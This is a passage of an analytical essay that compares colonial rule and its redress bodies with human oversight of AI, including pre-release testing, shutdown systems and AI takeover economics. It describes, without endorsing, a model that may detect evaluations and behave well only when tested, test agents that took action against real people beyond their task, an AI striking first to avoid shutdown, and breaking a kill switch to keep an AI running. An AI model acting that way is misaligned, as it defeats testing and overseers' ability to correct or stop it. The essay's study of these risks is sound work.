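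The Panel received more than 500 complaints, many from families who said that UN police had never properly investigated a relative's killing or disappearance. UNMIK could also change the Panel's rules. In October 2009, while the Panel was considering the deaths of two demonstrators whom UN police had shot with rubber bullets, UNMIK issued new rules that allowed no complaints after March 2010. The rules also required the Panel to suspend the case until a separate UN claims procedure had finished.

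The Panel's best-known case concerned Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian families who had lost their homes in 1999. UNMIK put them in camps on land contaminated with lead, and some stayed for more than ten years. In 2016 the Panel found that UNMIK had violated their rights, including the right to life, and recommended an apology and compensation. The next year the UN expressed regret and set up a voluntary fund for community projects, but it did not pay individual victims. In its final report, the Panel concluded that the whole process had failed the people who complained.

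In the mission's defence, Kosovo had no working courts or police when it arrived, and staff might have done less if they had feared lawsuits. The Panel's members were willing to find against the mission that had appointed them, and they produced a detailed official record of what had gone wrong, which the Samoan petitioners never got. But their findings did not bring the families any compensation.

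### Government tests of AI

Some governments now test AI models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the main bodies doing this. British law does not require developers to submit their models, so the institute relies on their cooperation, much as the Mandates Commission did with the ruling powers. In *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), Taylor describes it as carefully balancing its relations with developers against growing calls for regulation.

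AISI can test the party it supervises in situations that AISI chooses, which the Commission could not do. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would behave as people want.

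Considering that possibility is not the same as being sure of it, and the figure does not show that the model behaved differently as a result. The worst case is still worth working out. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, the chance that a single test exposes it is

$$0.04 \times 0.10 = 0.004$$

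or 0.4%. The testers would then need about 750 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave even once. They would need only 29 if it never suspected anything.

The calculation also depends on how the model behaves outside tests. If it suspected a test just as often in ordinary work, it would behave well there just as often, and its test results would be a fair guide to its conduct for as long as the suspicion lasted. The results would be misleading if it could tell tests from real work. AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, and they disagreed about whether scenarios designed to bring out a model's bad behaviour provide meaningful evidence.

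Colonial officials always knew when inspectors were coming. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and kept pollution low until it ended. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used on-board equipment to measure the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and found that one model emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

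The equivalent for AI would be to examine what a model does in ordinary use after its release. Developers hold most records of this use, so an outside body would need either a right to see them or another source of information. It could also investigate incidents, which show how a system behaved outside a test.

Testing can also cause harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. The institute had given them internet access to make the test realistic. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls and resumed most of its testing about the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The tighter controls make such an accident less likely, but they may also make it easier for a model to detect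 that it is being tested.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact, which he wants the G20 countries to reach during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four guardrails he proposes. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

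Governments have not yet negotiated any of this, and AISI has not yet published the technical standards for discussion. As proposed, the Compact covers reports and inspections and sets a general aim that people should be able to intervene. Burnham's outline does not specify what would happen to a developer that refused an inspection or ignored a finding. The G20 works by consensus and has no means of enforcing its decisions. Its members include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, just as the League's Council included Britain and France.

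The experts might also have little evidence on which to base a finding. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. An honest inspector may therefore have to say that a system passed every test but that the tests do not establish whether it is safe. Its developer could still advertise the pass, as New Zealand did with the Commission's report on Samoa.

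The four guardrails also lack a way for people affected by an AI's decisions to complain to the experts who check it. A team could test the budget AI for weeks without speaking to the midwife, who may be one of the few people who know that the road to the next hospital floods every winter.

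## Bargaining power that comes from being needed

Subjects could sometimes make a ruling power act if it needed their labour, taxes, soldiers or knowledge of the country. The bodies that supervised mandates and trust territories had no such power. Subjects could use this leverage without finding an ally abroad or understanding much of what the ruler was doing. But it lasts only as long as the ruler needs them, so it may not work on an AI that could do the same jobs itself.

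### Chiefs in Nigeria

Frederick Lugard took charge of Northern Nigeria in 1900, with a few thousand African soldiers and a small British staff to govern perhaps ten million people. By 1903 he had defeated Sokoto and Kano, the leading Muslim emirates, but his officials did not know who owned which field or what a village could afford to pay. The emirs' judges and tax collectors did, so Lugard replaced only the emirs who resisted and governed through the rest, the system of indirect rule for which he is known. The emirs collected the taxes and eventually kept, in general, about half for their own administrations.

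In February 1906 villagers at Satiru, near Sokoto, rose against both the British and the emirs, and routed a company of mounted infantry. Most of Lugard's troops were far away, and he might have lost the region if the Sultan of Sokoto had joined the revolt, but the Sultan sent men to help put it down. In March, troops under British command destroyed Satiru and killed about 2,000 people. Britain needed the emirs and left them with a good deal of power for decades, but the villagers did not benefit from this.

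Much of south-eastern Nigeria had no emirs, and Igbo and Ibibio villages there mostly made decisions in assemblies, while women also held their own meetings. British officials wanted one man to deal with in each place, so they gave selected men certificates, called warrants, that made them judges in new native courts. Some of these warrant chiefs had local standing, and others had simply been willing to talk to the British. In 1914 Lugard, by then governor-general of all Nigeria, stopped British officers from sitting on the courts, which made it easier for the chiefs to extort money.

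This resembled the northern system on paper. But a warrant chief owed his position to the certificate, and he often lacked the local knowledge the British needed from him, such as what the villages would put up with.

In 1928 the government began collecting a tax from men in the south-east. In November 1929 a warrant chief named Okugo sent a teacher round the town of Oloko to count people and animals, and the teacher told a widow, Nwanyeruwa, to count hers. The men's tax had started with a count, so the women concluded that they would be taxed next. They sent word to other villages and surrounded Okugo's house, singing and mocking him, a customary punishment known as "sitting on a man". A British court sent Okugo to prison for two years.

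The protests became known as the Women's War. Tens of thousands of women joined in across two provinces. They made warrant chiefs hand over their caps of office, wrecked native courts and looted European trading stores. Police and soldiers shot more than 50 women dead.

In 1930 a commission that included two African lawyers heard nearly 500 witnesses. Officials then studied how the villages had governed themselves, and in the early 1930s the government replaced the warrant chiefs with larger courts and councils that followed local custom more closely. It dropped the idea of taxing the women, though the men went on paying. The political scientist Judith Van Allen argued in 1972 that women still had less power than before colonial rule, because the new bodies had few female members and the British did not recognize the women's own meetings.

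The women had some economic power because they grew much of the region's food and helped produce palm oil, its main export. But they won the reforms mainly by showing that the courts could not work in villages that rejected them. In the late 1930s, Britain had fewer than 400 administrative officers for about 20 million people in Nigeria, too few to run the courts itself.

### The Indian soldiers of 1857

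The East India Company depended even more directly on the people it ruled. In 1857 it had five or six Indian soldiers for every European one. Many men in its Bengal army came from Awadh, a kingdom the company had annexed the year before. That spring, soldiers heard that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with cow and pig fat. They had to tear the cartridges open with their teeth, so the fat would have defiled both Hindus and Muslims. At Meerut 85 cavalrymen refused the cartridges, and a court martial sentenced them to hard labour. On 10 May their comrades freed them, killed Europeans in the town and set off for Delhi.

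Most of the Bengal army's infantry regiments mutinied or had to give up their weapons. The armies of Madras and Bombay largely stayed loyal, and Britain needed Sikh, Punjabi Muslim and Gurkha soldiers to retake Delhi in September.

This dependence did not make the British merciful. Rebels at Kanpur had killed well over a hundred captive British women and children, and British columns took revenge on people who had nothing to do with it. They burned villages and hanged villagers along the roads, often without a trial. They tied captured mutineers to the mouths of cannon and fired. After Delhi fell, soldiers looted and killed, and the army drove out most of the inhabitants. No reliable count of the Indian dead exists.

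In 1858, after the mutiny, Parliament ended the East India Company's rule, and a proclamation by Queen Victoria promised to leave Indian religions alone, honour the princes' treaties and admit qualified Indians to public office. The government also stopped relying so heavily on one group of soldiers. A royal commission recommended one European soldier for every two Indians in Bengal, and one for every three elsewhere. British troops took over nearly all the artillery, and recruiters turned to the Punjab and Nepal. The mutiny won Indians some concessions, but it also led Britain to reduce the dependence that had given them leverage.

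### What a selfish ruler takes

In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson explained why a purely greedy ruler might limit what he takes from his subjects. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out gains more by taking a regular share, because people who expect to keep some of what they produce will produce more for him to tax.

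Suppose the subjects of such a ruler would produce 100 a year if untaxed, and that output falls in proportion to the tax rate. At a rate of $t$ they produce $100(1-t)$, and the ruler collects

$$R(t) = 100\,t\,(1-t)$$

The ruler collects the most at a rate of 50%, when the subjects produce 50 and it takes 25. At 60% it would collect only 24, and at 90% only 9.

Suppose the ruler could also seize the land and tools and use them without the subjects. If it could make only 20 alone, it would leave the land and tools with the subjects, because the tax brings in 25. If it could make 40, it would seize them. The country would be poorer, because the subjects produced 50 even under the tax, but the ruler would have 40 instead of 25.

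The subjects might get little warning. Say the ruler can make 20 alone this year and that this grows by 10% a year, while its tax revenue grows by 2%. Three years later it would do better without them. Until then the tax rate stays at 50%, so subjects who judged the danger by the ruler's behavior would see no change.

Both sides could do better with a bargain. If the subjects handed over a fixed 45 a year, with no tax on anything beyond that, they would produce 100 again and keep 55, and the ruler would get more than the 40 it could make alone. But the ruler could take the other 55 after the harvest, and subjects who expected that would not grow it. Because nobody could hold the ruler to its promise, the subjects could lose their land even though they were far more productive than whatever replaced them.

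Even a ruler that needs its subjects has a limited interest in their welfare. Its revenue is a quarter of what they would produce untaxed, so it would pay for a road only if the road raised untaxed output by more than four times its cost. The model also treats the subjects as a single body. A ruler that could deal with people individually might look after the best workers and stop feeding anyone who cost more than they brought in.

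### If the state stops needing its citizens

Governments have often looked after people whose service they expected to need. During the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, British army doctors rejected so many volunteers as unfit that the government set up a committee on the nation's health. Meals for poor schoolchildren and medical inspections in schools followed within a few years. A state that fought with autonomous weapons and got its revenue from taxing data centres would have less military or economic reason to care whether babies in the midwife's town were born healthy.

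*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) generalizes from such cases. People steer states, economies and cultures partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and partly just by being necessary. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI takes over the work, institutions could drift away from what people want even if every AI does as its owner asks.

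Kulveit and colleagues concentrate on taxes, security and law when they discuss states. A government that gets its revenue from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Human soldiers and police can refuse an order, as the cavalrymen at Meerut did, and a government that harms their families risks a coup. Automated forces would remove that risk and could stop a protest before it grew. Officials and judges now use discretion when they apply the law. If AIs draft and interpret the law, citizens may need another AI to understand it.

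People could lose this bargaining power without anyone planning it. A country that keeps humans in its army and ministries may fall behind one that replaces them with AI, and AI administrators would be cheaper and would not take bribes. In the milder outcome, people are well off and still vote, but have little influence. In the worse one, they compete with AI for land and energy and can no longer afford necessities.

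Kulveit and colleagues think that having the state tax AI and share out the money would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process. Their suggestions start with measuring it, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AIs make.

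The nearest existing cases are rentier states, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil. Several oil monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government, as the argument predicts. Norway remained a democracy after oil made it rich, but it had been one for decades before it found any oil. Political scientists disagree about the general pattern. Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a longer period, did not.

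Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. Most no longer work or fight, yet governments in rich democracies treat them generously because they vote. So formal rights can protect people whose work is no longer needed. But pensioners live among working relatives, and human officials count their votes and pay their pensions. Oil states also need human police, soldiers and clerks. These examples therefore show that a democracy can survive without needing its citizens' taxes, but not whether it could survive without needing their work or obedience either, because no country has yet been in that position.

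### A superintelligence that prefers to tax

Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that any AI is hostile. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, assumes an AI that gives human welfare no weight and tries to get as many resources as it can. He argues that even this AI would usually not take everything. In his example, the AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc.

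Thompson considers three cases, each of which leaves humans in a weaker position. In the first, their government can punish theft, and the AI trades as long as people would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating the theft. In the second, the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals. If it takes too much, people move some of their production into a rival's territory, so it takes only part of what they produce. In the third, there is a single AI, and people have no rival's territory to move to. Here Thompson borrows Olson's reasoning and concludes that the AI would rule as a "rational autocrat".

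Let $S$ be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, $s$ what it gets in each later year after that, and $T$ what it could collect every year by taxing. If $\delta$ is the value it puts on income a year from now, as a fraction of the same income today, it prefers to tax when

$$\delta \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s}$$

With the numbers from Olson's model, a tax yields 25 a year and taking a whole year's output yields 50 once. If the ruined subjects then yield 10 a year, the AI taxes as long as $\delta$ is at least 0.625. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

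In his last case, the AI has only one chance to deal with people and no stake in their future. He adapts a model that the economist Peter Leeson built from banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The humans produce only enough to live on, so the AI can steal almost nothing. If it wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance, which a moderately patient AI does. An impatient AI ignores the humans.

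Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish nor escape the AI and the AI is short-sighted. But the model also assumes that $T$ is greater than $s$, so that living, taxed people are worth more to the AI than whatever it has left after ruining them. Suppose the AI can run the mines itself and make 40 a year with the seized equipment. Then $s$ is 40 and $T$ is 25, and no amount of patience on the AI's part would protect the humans. A patient AI would have even more reason to take everything, because it would care more about the later years, when it would be better off without them.

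Thompson knows he needs this assumption and defends it in a footnote, arguing that a superintelligence would have better things to do with its computing power than mine zinc. He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

The assumption about patience is doubtful too. Leopold II had the Congo to himself for more than twenty years and still ravaged it. He knew that rubber prices would fall once the trees on plantations elsewhere matured, so he would have had reason to hurry even if he had expected to live for ever. An AI that expected its developer to replace it with a newer model next year, or a rival to overtake it, might also take as much as it could before that happened.

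Moving to a rival's territory helps only if the rivals keep competing and have room for newcomers. Rivals can stop competing by merging, as Rhodes did with Maund's employers. Thompson treats collusion between AIs as one way to reach his third case, in which people have no exit.

People who are worth keeping can also have terrible lives. Thompson accepts that his autocrat might enslave people, and says that it would then feed, educate and nurse them as far as this raised their output. In most of the eighteenth-century Caribbean sugar colonies, more enslaved people died than were born, and planters bought replacements from Africa. As captives became more expensive, some planters began rewarding enslaved women for raising children, and they had even more reason to do so after Britain banned the trade in 1807. Self-interest restrained the planters a little, but how much depended on the price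 of a replacement. An AI might be able to replace people with robots that get cheaper every year, which would weaken that restraint.

### Legal rights for AI

A ruler that could make enforceable promises might do better than one that just takes. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to set up such promises early, while humans still own the computers. They propose letting AIs as capable as people make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or their belongings, as companies already can.

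Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A developer that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and an AI that expects this has a reason to strike first. They model this situation with illustrative payoffs.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
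| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. If neither attacked, each would get 3,000. A treaty not to attack would be worthless, because no one could sue the winner of a war.

Giving AIs only a right not to be deleted would not reliably help either. To make obedience worthwhile for the AI, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of the 5,000 they could gain if it didn't fight back, and they would have to keep more than 3,000 for the arrangement to be attractive to them. Both are possible with a gain of 5,000, but if the gain were 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides.

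Trade creates value that both sides can share. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack, and both can gain more by continuing to trade.

That calculation does not discount the future. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more exchanges before peace became the better choice, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of exchanges is enough. If each side expects a chance $p$ after every exchange that trade will end for good, the whole series is worth $3/p$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $p$ is below 0.06%. This condition is easier to meet than it looks if people and AIs make thousands of deals a day, but an AI that expected to lose its rights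 after the next election might not meet it.

Humans and AIs still need to trust each other even when trade benefits both. In the new game, each side does best by trading if the other trades and by attacking if it expects an attack, so a false alarm could still start a war. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs a general right to privacy, because privacy would make people more likely to misjudge an AI's strength. They would also deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves freely.

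Their argument, like Thompson's, depends on people having something to sell. It relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a busy lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour gains by paying an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them faster herself. Whether an AI would gain from hiring people depends on what it is short of. An AI short of computer chips could hire people to look after its machines, since people don't run on chips. An AI short of energy would have less reason to hire them, because people use energy to live.

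Suppose a robot needs 5 kilowatt-hours to service a rack of computers. A person can service one rack a day, but needs 20 kilowatt-hours a day for food, heating and light. The AI would give the person at most 5 kilowatt-hours for the job, so the person could find work and still starve. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument fails if AI is short of energy in this way, and that the AI would then have reason to seize the power supply.

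The proposal could also speed up what Kulveit and colleagues fear. If AIs owned property and paid tax on it, governments would have new taxpayers to please, perhaps much richer than the human ones. Human courts could enforce the contracts at first, but the AIs would have to trust them. If AIs later ran the courts, people would be in Lone Wolf's position, with a valid agreement but only the other party's judges to hear the case.

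### The power to switch it off

People can have leverage over an AI that doesn't need their work if they control the computers it runs on. In November 2026, OpenAI described a system that gives the company this power over its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

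凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how OpenAI's Control Room can stop a training job. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. If they find a serious problem, they can send the job's identification number to Control Room, and the next time the job asks for output, the computers check its permission and refuse. A store of recent permissions delays the refusal, and OpenAI is trying to remove that delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until it works again. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, while the company's public services have separate arrangements for taking a model offline.

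The 35 seconds start when a person or system decides to intervene, which may be long after the trouble began. AI monitors make part of that decision, and they depend on the model's reasoning being readable. Still, this is a much stronger check than any colonial subject had, and OpenAI can use it without asking the model for anything.

It can do so with fairly little disruption because only its own staff depend on research jobs, though caution can still affect how fast they work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes new safeguards that are guiding how fast the company develops its models.

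In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, even though engineers knew the cause within hours and nobody had to replace the software permanently. Stopping an AI that ran a country's hospitals, payments and power grid would be far more disruptive.

Thompson's first case shows how dependence on an AI makes it harder to justify switching it off. People punish an AI only when punishing it would hurt them less than the harm it does. If switching it off would cut a country's yearly output by a tenth, the AI could do almost that much damage before anyone had a good reason to stop it. Harm that recurred every year could still justify accepting that loss once, but the ministers who switched the AI off would have to get through the first winter without it.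 The budget AI's parliament has the same difficulty. It keeps its legal right to switch the system off, but doing so would cause more disruption with every service that comes to rely on the AI.

Dependence would also put pressure on the design of the safety system. Control Room stops everything when it fails, which is sensible in a laboratory. In a hospital, the same rule would cut off patients' care whenever the safety system failed. Engineers would therefore have good reasons to let the AI keep running when the switch failed. If they did, anyone who wanted to keep the AI running, including the AI itself, could do so by breaking the switch.

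A country could limit the disruption of withdrawing the AI by keeping a replacement ready, much as the Qing court had Hart to replace Lay. The replacement might be a simpler system from another developer, or trained people with paper records. The country could also withdraw the AI from one service at a time and practise doing so, for example by running its hospitals without it for two days a year. Patients would wait longer on those days and some might come to harm, so every government would be tempted to postpone them. Each postponement would leave the staff less practised and make the next attempt more dangerous.

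## Arrangements that the governed accepted, and why

People who could remove an AI ruler might decide to keep it. Some peoples under stronger states have made a similar choice. The Cook Islands, for example, have had a legal right to leave New Zealand since 1965 and have never used it.

An observer can easily mistake quiet for acceptance. Villagers in northern Nigeria were quiet after British-led troops destroyed Satiru, but that hardly shows they thought Britain had a right to tax them. People show acceptance more clearly when they can refuse with little risk, for instance in a secret ballot. Even then they may be wrong about their ruler, so their acceptance doesn't prove that the ruler has a right to rule.

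Governing well may not win acceptance either. Social media companies made it far easier to publish and organise, yet many people came to question why a few firms should set the rules for public speech. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses this example to argue that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. People also ask who gave a ruler its power, whether they can follow its reasons and how they can challenge it.

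### Four tests of a right to rule

The simplest test of a ruler's right to rule is whether people live better under it than they would under any available alternative. This test works only if people agree on what living better means and somebody can compare the ruler with alternatives nobody has tried. If an AI halved hospital deaths and also closed half the country's village schools, people who agreed on every figure could still disagree about whether it had passed.

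The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a narrower test, the service conception of authority, in which an authority's job is to help people act on reasons they already have. A skipper has reason to keep her crew alive. If she does this better by obeying the harbour master's orders to stay in port than by judging the weather herself, he has authority over her in that matter. She should let his order replace her own estimate, because she would lose the benefit if she reconsidered every order. He has no such authority where obeying him would not help her act on her own reasons. A government may therefore have authority over most people on the safety of medicines but none over an expert pharmacologist. Raz also made an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves even if they decide badly, such as whom to marry.

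As Rost points out, Raz's test depends on people being able to judge an authority's record for themselves. A skipper deciding whether to follow a harbour master's weather advice, for example, needs to know whether the boats that ignored it came back, but she doesn't need to understand meteorology.

The political philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best does not entitle someone to be in charge, and calls the mistake of assuming it does the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor can be right about what someone should eat without having the right to control their diet. Estlund's argument assumes that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view among them could accept, a premise that someone who judges governments by their results could reject. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, and may suspect even real experts of undetected biases, so no plan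 to hand power to the wise meets his condition. Estlund still cares about results, and defends democracy partly because he thinks it makes better decisions than chance would. An AI with a long public record might overcome the disagreement about who is expert, but the suspicion of undetected bias would be harder to answer.

Philip Pettit's test concerns the power a ruler has, however the ruler uses it. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and a person is dominated when someone else can interfere with them at will. The slave of a kind master may live much as she likes, but only as long as he stays kind. A state avoids dominating its citizens if they share control of it equally and can effectively contest what it does. They must also be able to recognise arbitrary interference. A benevolent AI that nobody could effectively contest would fail this test.

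Critics reply that nobody could be free in Pettit's sense, because any large enough group of neighbours could gang up on one person. A commenter raised a similar objection to Kokotajlo's idea of a trust handoff. One answer is that neighbours who have not organised cannot yet act together. That would be less reassuring to someone living among thousands of copies of one AI, since the copies might need very little organising to act together.

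### Princes under British supervision

In 1911, hereditary princes ruled about 45% of the area of British India and 23% of its people. Britain controlled their defence and foreign policy, while the princes mostly ran their own taxes, courts and schools. Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, asked whether districts fared better in the long run under princes or British officials.

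Simply comparing the districts Britain ruled directly with those ruled by princes would mislead, because Britain had chosen which land to annex. The directly ruled districts got about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year, against about 1,080 in the princely ones, and were better for farming. Iyer needed cases in which luck had decided who ruled, and found them in a policy of Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856. Earlier governors had usually let a prince without a natural heir adopt one, but Dalhousie refused to recognise adopted heirs and claimed the state for Britain when such a prince died.

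Eight princes in Iyer's data died without natural heirs in those years, and Britain kept four of their states. Of the other 65 states, Dalhousie annexed only three. A prince's failure to leave an heir in that particular period should have had no effect of its own on village roads more than a century later. Iyer therefore compared all the districts of the eight heirless princes, annexed or not, with the other districts that had still been princely in 1848. After she allowed for geography, the share of villages with a good road was 13.4 percentage points lower in the heirless princes' districts, and the chance of annexation was 67.3 points higher. If the deaths affected roads only through annexation, then the effect of direct rule on a district was

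$$\frac{-0.134}{0.673} \approx -0.20$$

or 20 percentage points fewer villages with a road. Iyer used the same method for other outcomes.

| | Average district | Estimated effect of direct British rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Villages with a middle school, 1981 and 1991 | 24.9% | 9.1 points lower |
| Villages with a small health centre, 1981 and 1991 | 7.5% | 5.3 points lower |
| Villages with a good road, 1981 and 1991 | 43.4% | 19.8 points lower |
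| Infant deaths per 1,000 births, 1991 | 80 | 27 higher |
| People below the poverty line, 1993 | 31.5% | 12.3 points higher |

She found no clear effect on literacy or crop yields. As a check, she looked at states whose princes died without heirs between 1858 and 1884, after Britain had stopped annexing states for that reason. Districts in those states were not clearly worse off, which supports her view that annexation caused the gap.

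Eight deaths are still little evidence for such a broad claim. When Iyer compared districts only with others in the same modern Indian state, the estimated gap in public goods shrank by about three quarters. *The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir, 2024) found that the gap had disappeared by 2001, after Indian governments had spent decades bringing schools, clinics and roads to villages that lacked them. Other researchers have found advantages in British-ruled areas, including more private investment and less inequality between castes.

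Iyer suggests that the princes had better incentives than British officials. A typical state had four or five rulers between 1858 and 1947, whereas two thirds of British district officers in 1936 had been in their posts for less than a year. A British officer who did badly could expect a transfer, while a prince who provoked widespread protest by governing badly could lose his throne, and 21 of the 71 states had a ruler deposed. Districts whose princes Britain had deposed did no better than directly ruled ones. The threat of removal may have made the other princes govern more carefully, or Britain may have deposed the worst ones.

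Subjects did not have to understand much for this to work. They could see whether the school had a teacher, and their protests might reach someone with power over the prince. But Iyer measured public services, which are weak evidence of consent. The princes also taxed their people more heavily than British officials taxed theirs. Mysore and Travancore arguably provided the best services of any princely states, but large movements in both demanded elected government in the 1930s and 1940s. Mysore's maharaja may have delivered good results, but many of his subjects evidently agreed with Estlund that this did not give him the right to rule, and he gave way in October 1947 after weeks of protest.

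The villagers who stayed quiet may have been content with their prince, attached to his family, or unable to imagine getting rid of him. They had no vote on whether to have a prince or whether Britain should supervise him.

### A standing right to leave

New Zealand governed the Cook Islands, in the South Pacific, from 1901. In 1962 it offered the islands' assembly a choice between independence, integration with New Zealand, a federation with other Polynesian islands, and self-government, and the assembly chose self-government. The proposed constitution was a main issue in the April 1965 election, which United Nations observers watched. The new assembly then approved the constitution with some changes.

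Under the resulting arrangement, free association, the islands make their own laws and their people remain New Zealand citizens. New Zealand has responsibilities for defence and foreign affairs, and is supposed to consult the islands' government in carrying them out. The islands can end the association without New Zealand's agreement if two thirds of their parliament and two thirds of voters in a referendum approve.

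A right to leave an arrangement meets much of Pettit's demand, because a government that can end the arrangement has less to fear from its partner's whims. It also means that people don't have to understand most of what the stronger party does. Cook Islanders mainly had to know who made their laws, where they were allowed to live and what they would lose by leaving the arrangement. Many could ask relatives in Auckland, since several times as many Cook Islanders live in New Zealand as at home.

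But their New Zealand citizenship also makes leaving harder. In late 2024 the islands' prime minister, Mark Brown, proposed a separate passport, but dropped the plan after New Zealand said it would require full independence. In February 2025 he signed a partnership agreement with China, and New Zealand complained that he had not consulted it properly. By June it had paused NZ$18.2 million in funding. The islands were free to leave throughout the dispute, but that gave them little protection when they wanted to stay on different terms.

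Tokelau, three atolls with about 1,500 people, has remained a New Zealand territory. It voted on free association in February 2006 and again in October 2007, with the United Nations observing. Tokelau's own assembly had required a two-thirds majority for the change. In 2006 the proposal got 349 of 581 valid votes, or 60%. In 2007 it got 446 votes, or 64%, and fell 16 votes short.

A majority had therefore voted to change a status that Tokelau still has. Tokelauans nevertheless accepted both results, and their leaders put the question aside after the second. They seem to have regarded the procedure as their own, because New Zealand had not imposed the threshold and its government had supported the change. Some opponents feared losing New Zealand's money and citizenship, although the draft treaty promised both. As a small and remote people, Tokelauans had reason to wonder how firmly a later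 New Zealand government would keep that promise, and they could not learn this from the treaty's wording.

A high threshold protects people from a change that a bare majority might regret, but it also favours the existing arrangement. If a country needed two thirds of the vote to stop an AI from managing its budget, the AI could stay with the support of little more than a third. Whoever wrote that rule would strongly influence whether the AI appeared to have the public's consent.

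### Redress through the Waitangi Tribunal

Māori had no prospect of leaving the state that ruled them, because by the twentieth century they were a minority in their own country. They eventually got a way to complain in 1975, when New Zealand's parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal to hear claims that the government had breached the principles of the 1840 treaty. At first the tribunal could consider only events from 1975 onwards, which left out nearly all the land that Māori had lost. In 1985 parliament allowed it to consider events going back to 1840.

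Any Māori can bring a claim. The Tribunal has both Māori and non-Māori members, can commission research and summon witnesses, and often sits at the claimants' meeting grounds. For the purposes of its work, it alone decides what the treaty means. The law requires it to consider both texts, so a chief's descendants could finally rely on the Māori text before an official body.

The government doesn't have to follow most of the Tribunal's recommendations. The main exception is that the Tribunal can order the government to return certain land that once belonged to the state, including some forests. It has hardly ever used this power, partly because governments have preferred to negotiate.

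In 2014 the Tribunal found that the northern chiefs had not ceded sovereignty. It concluded that they had agreed to share power with a governor and had kept the authority to make and enforce law over their own people. But it said it was drawing no conclusion about the sovereignty the government exercises today. Chris Finlayson, the minister responsible for treaty negotiations, responded that the Crown unquestionably had sovereignty. The finding undermined the claim that the state's authority came from the chiefs' consent, but the state went on governing as before.

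Settlements have had more practical effect. A tribe negotiates directly with the government, sometimes after a Tribunal report, and usually receives an apology, some land, money and an agreed account of what happened. Waikato-Tainui in 1995 and Ngāi Tahu in 1998 each received NZ$170 million. Estimates put Ngāi Tahu's losses above NZ$10 billion, so the payment covered less than 2% of them.

Members of a tribe vote on its settlement before it takes effect. A vote in favour is some evidence of acceptance, but rejecting a settlement usually meant waiting years longer, and accepting one prevents the courts and the Tribunal from reopening the same historical claims. Māori gatherings around the country rejected a 1994 government plan to cap the total at NZ$1 billion. This pressure made the government drop the cap, but it still paid far less than the land was worth. Many claimants also wanted a public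 record of what had happened to their families, and the process did more to provide that than to compensate them financially.

The process required a great deal of understanding, but most claimants did not need to have it themselves. Historians had to trace old land sales through government archives, which they could do because the papers had survived and both sides could read them. Māori could also vote in the country they were complaining about, an advantage that the families who complained to the UN's panel in Kosovo lacked.

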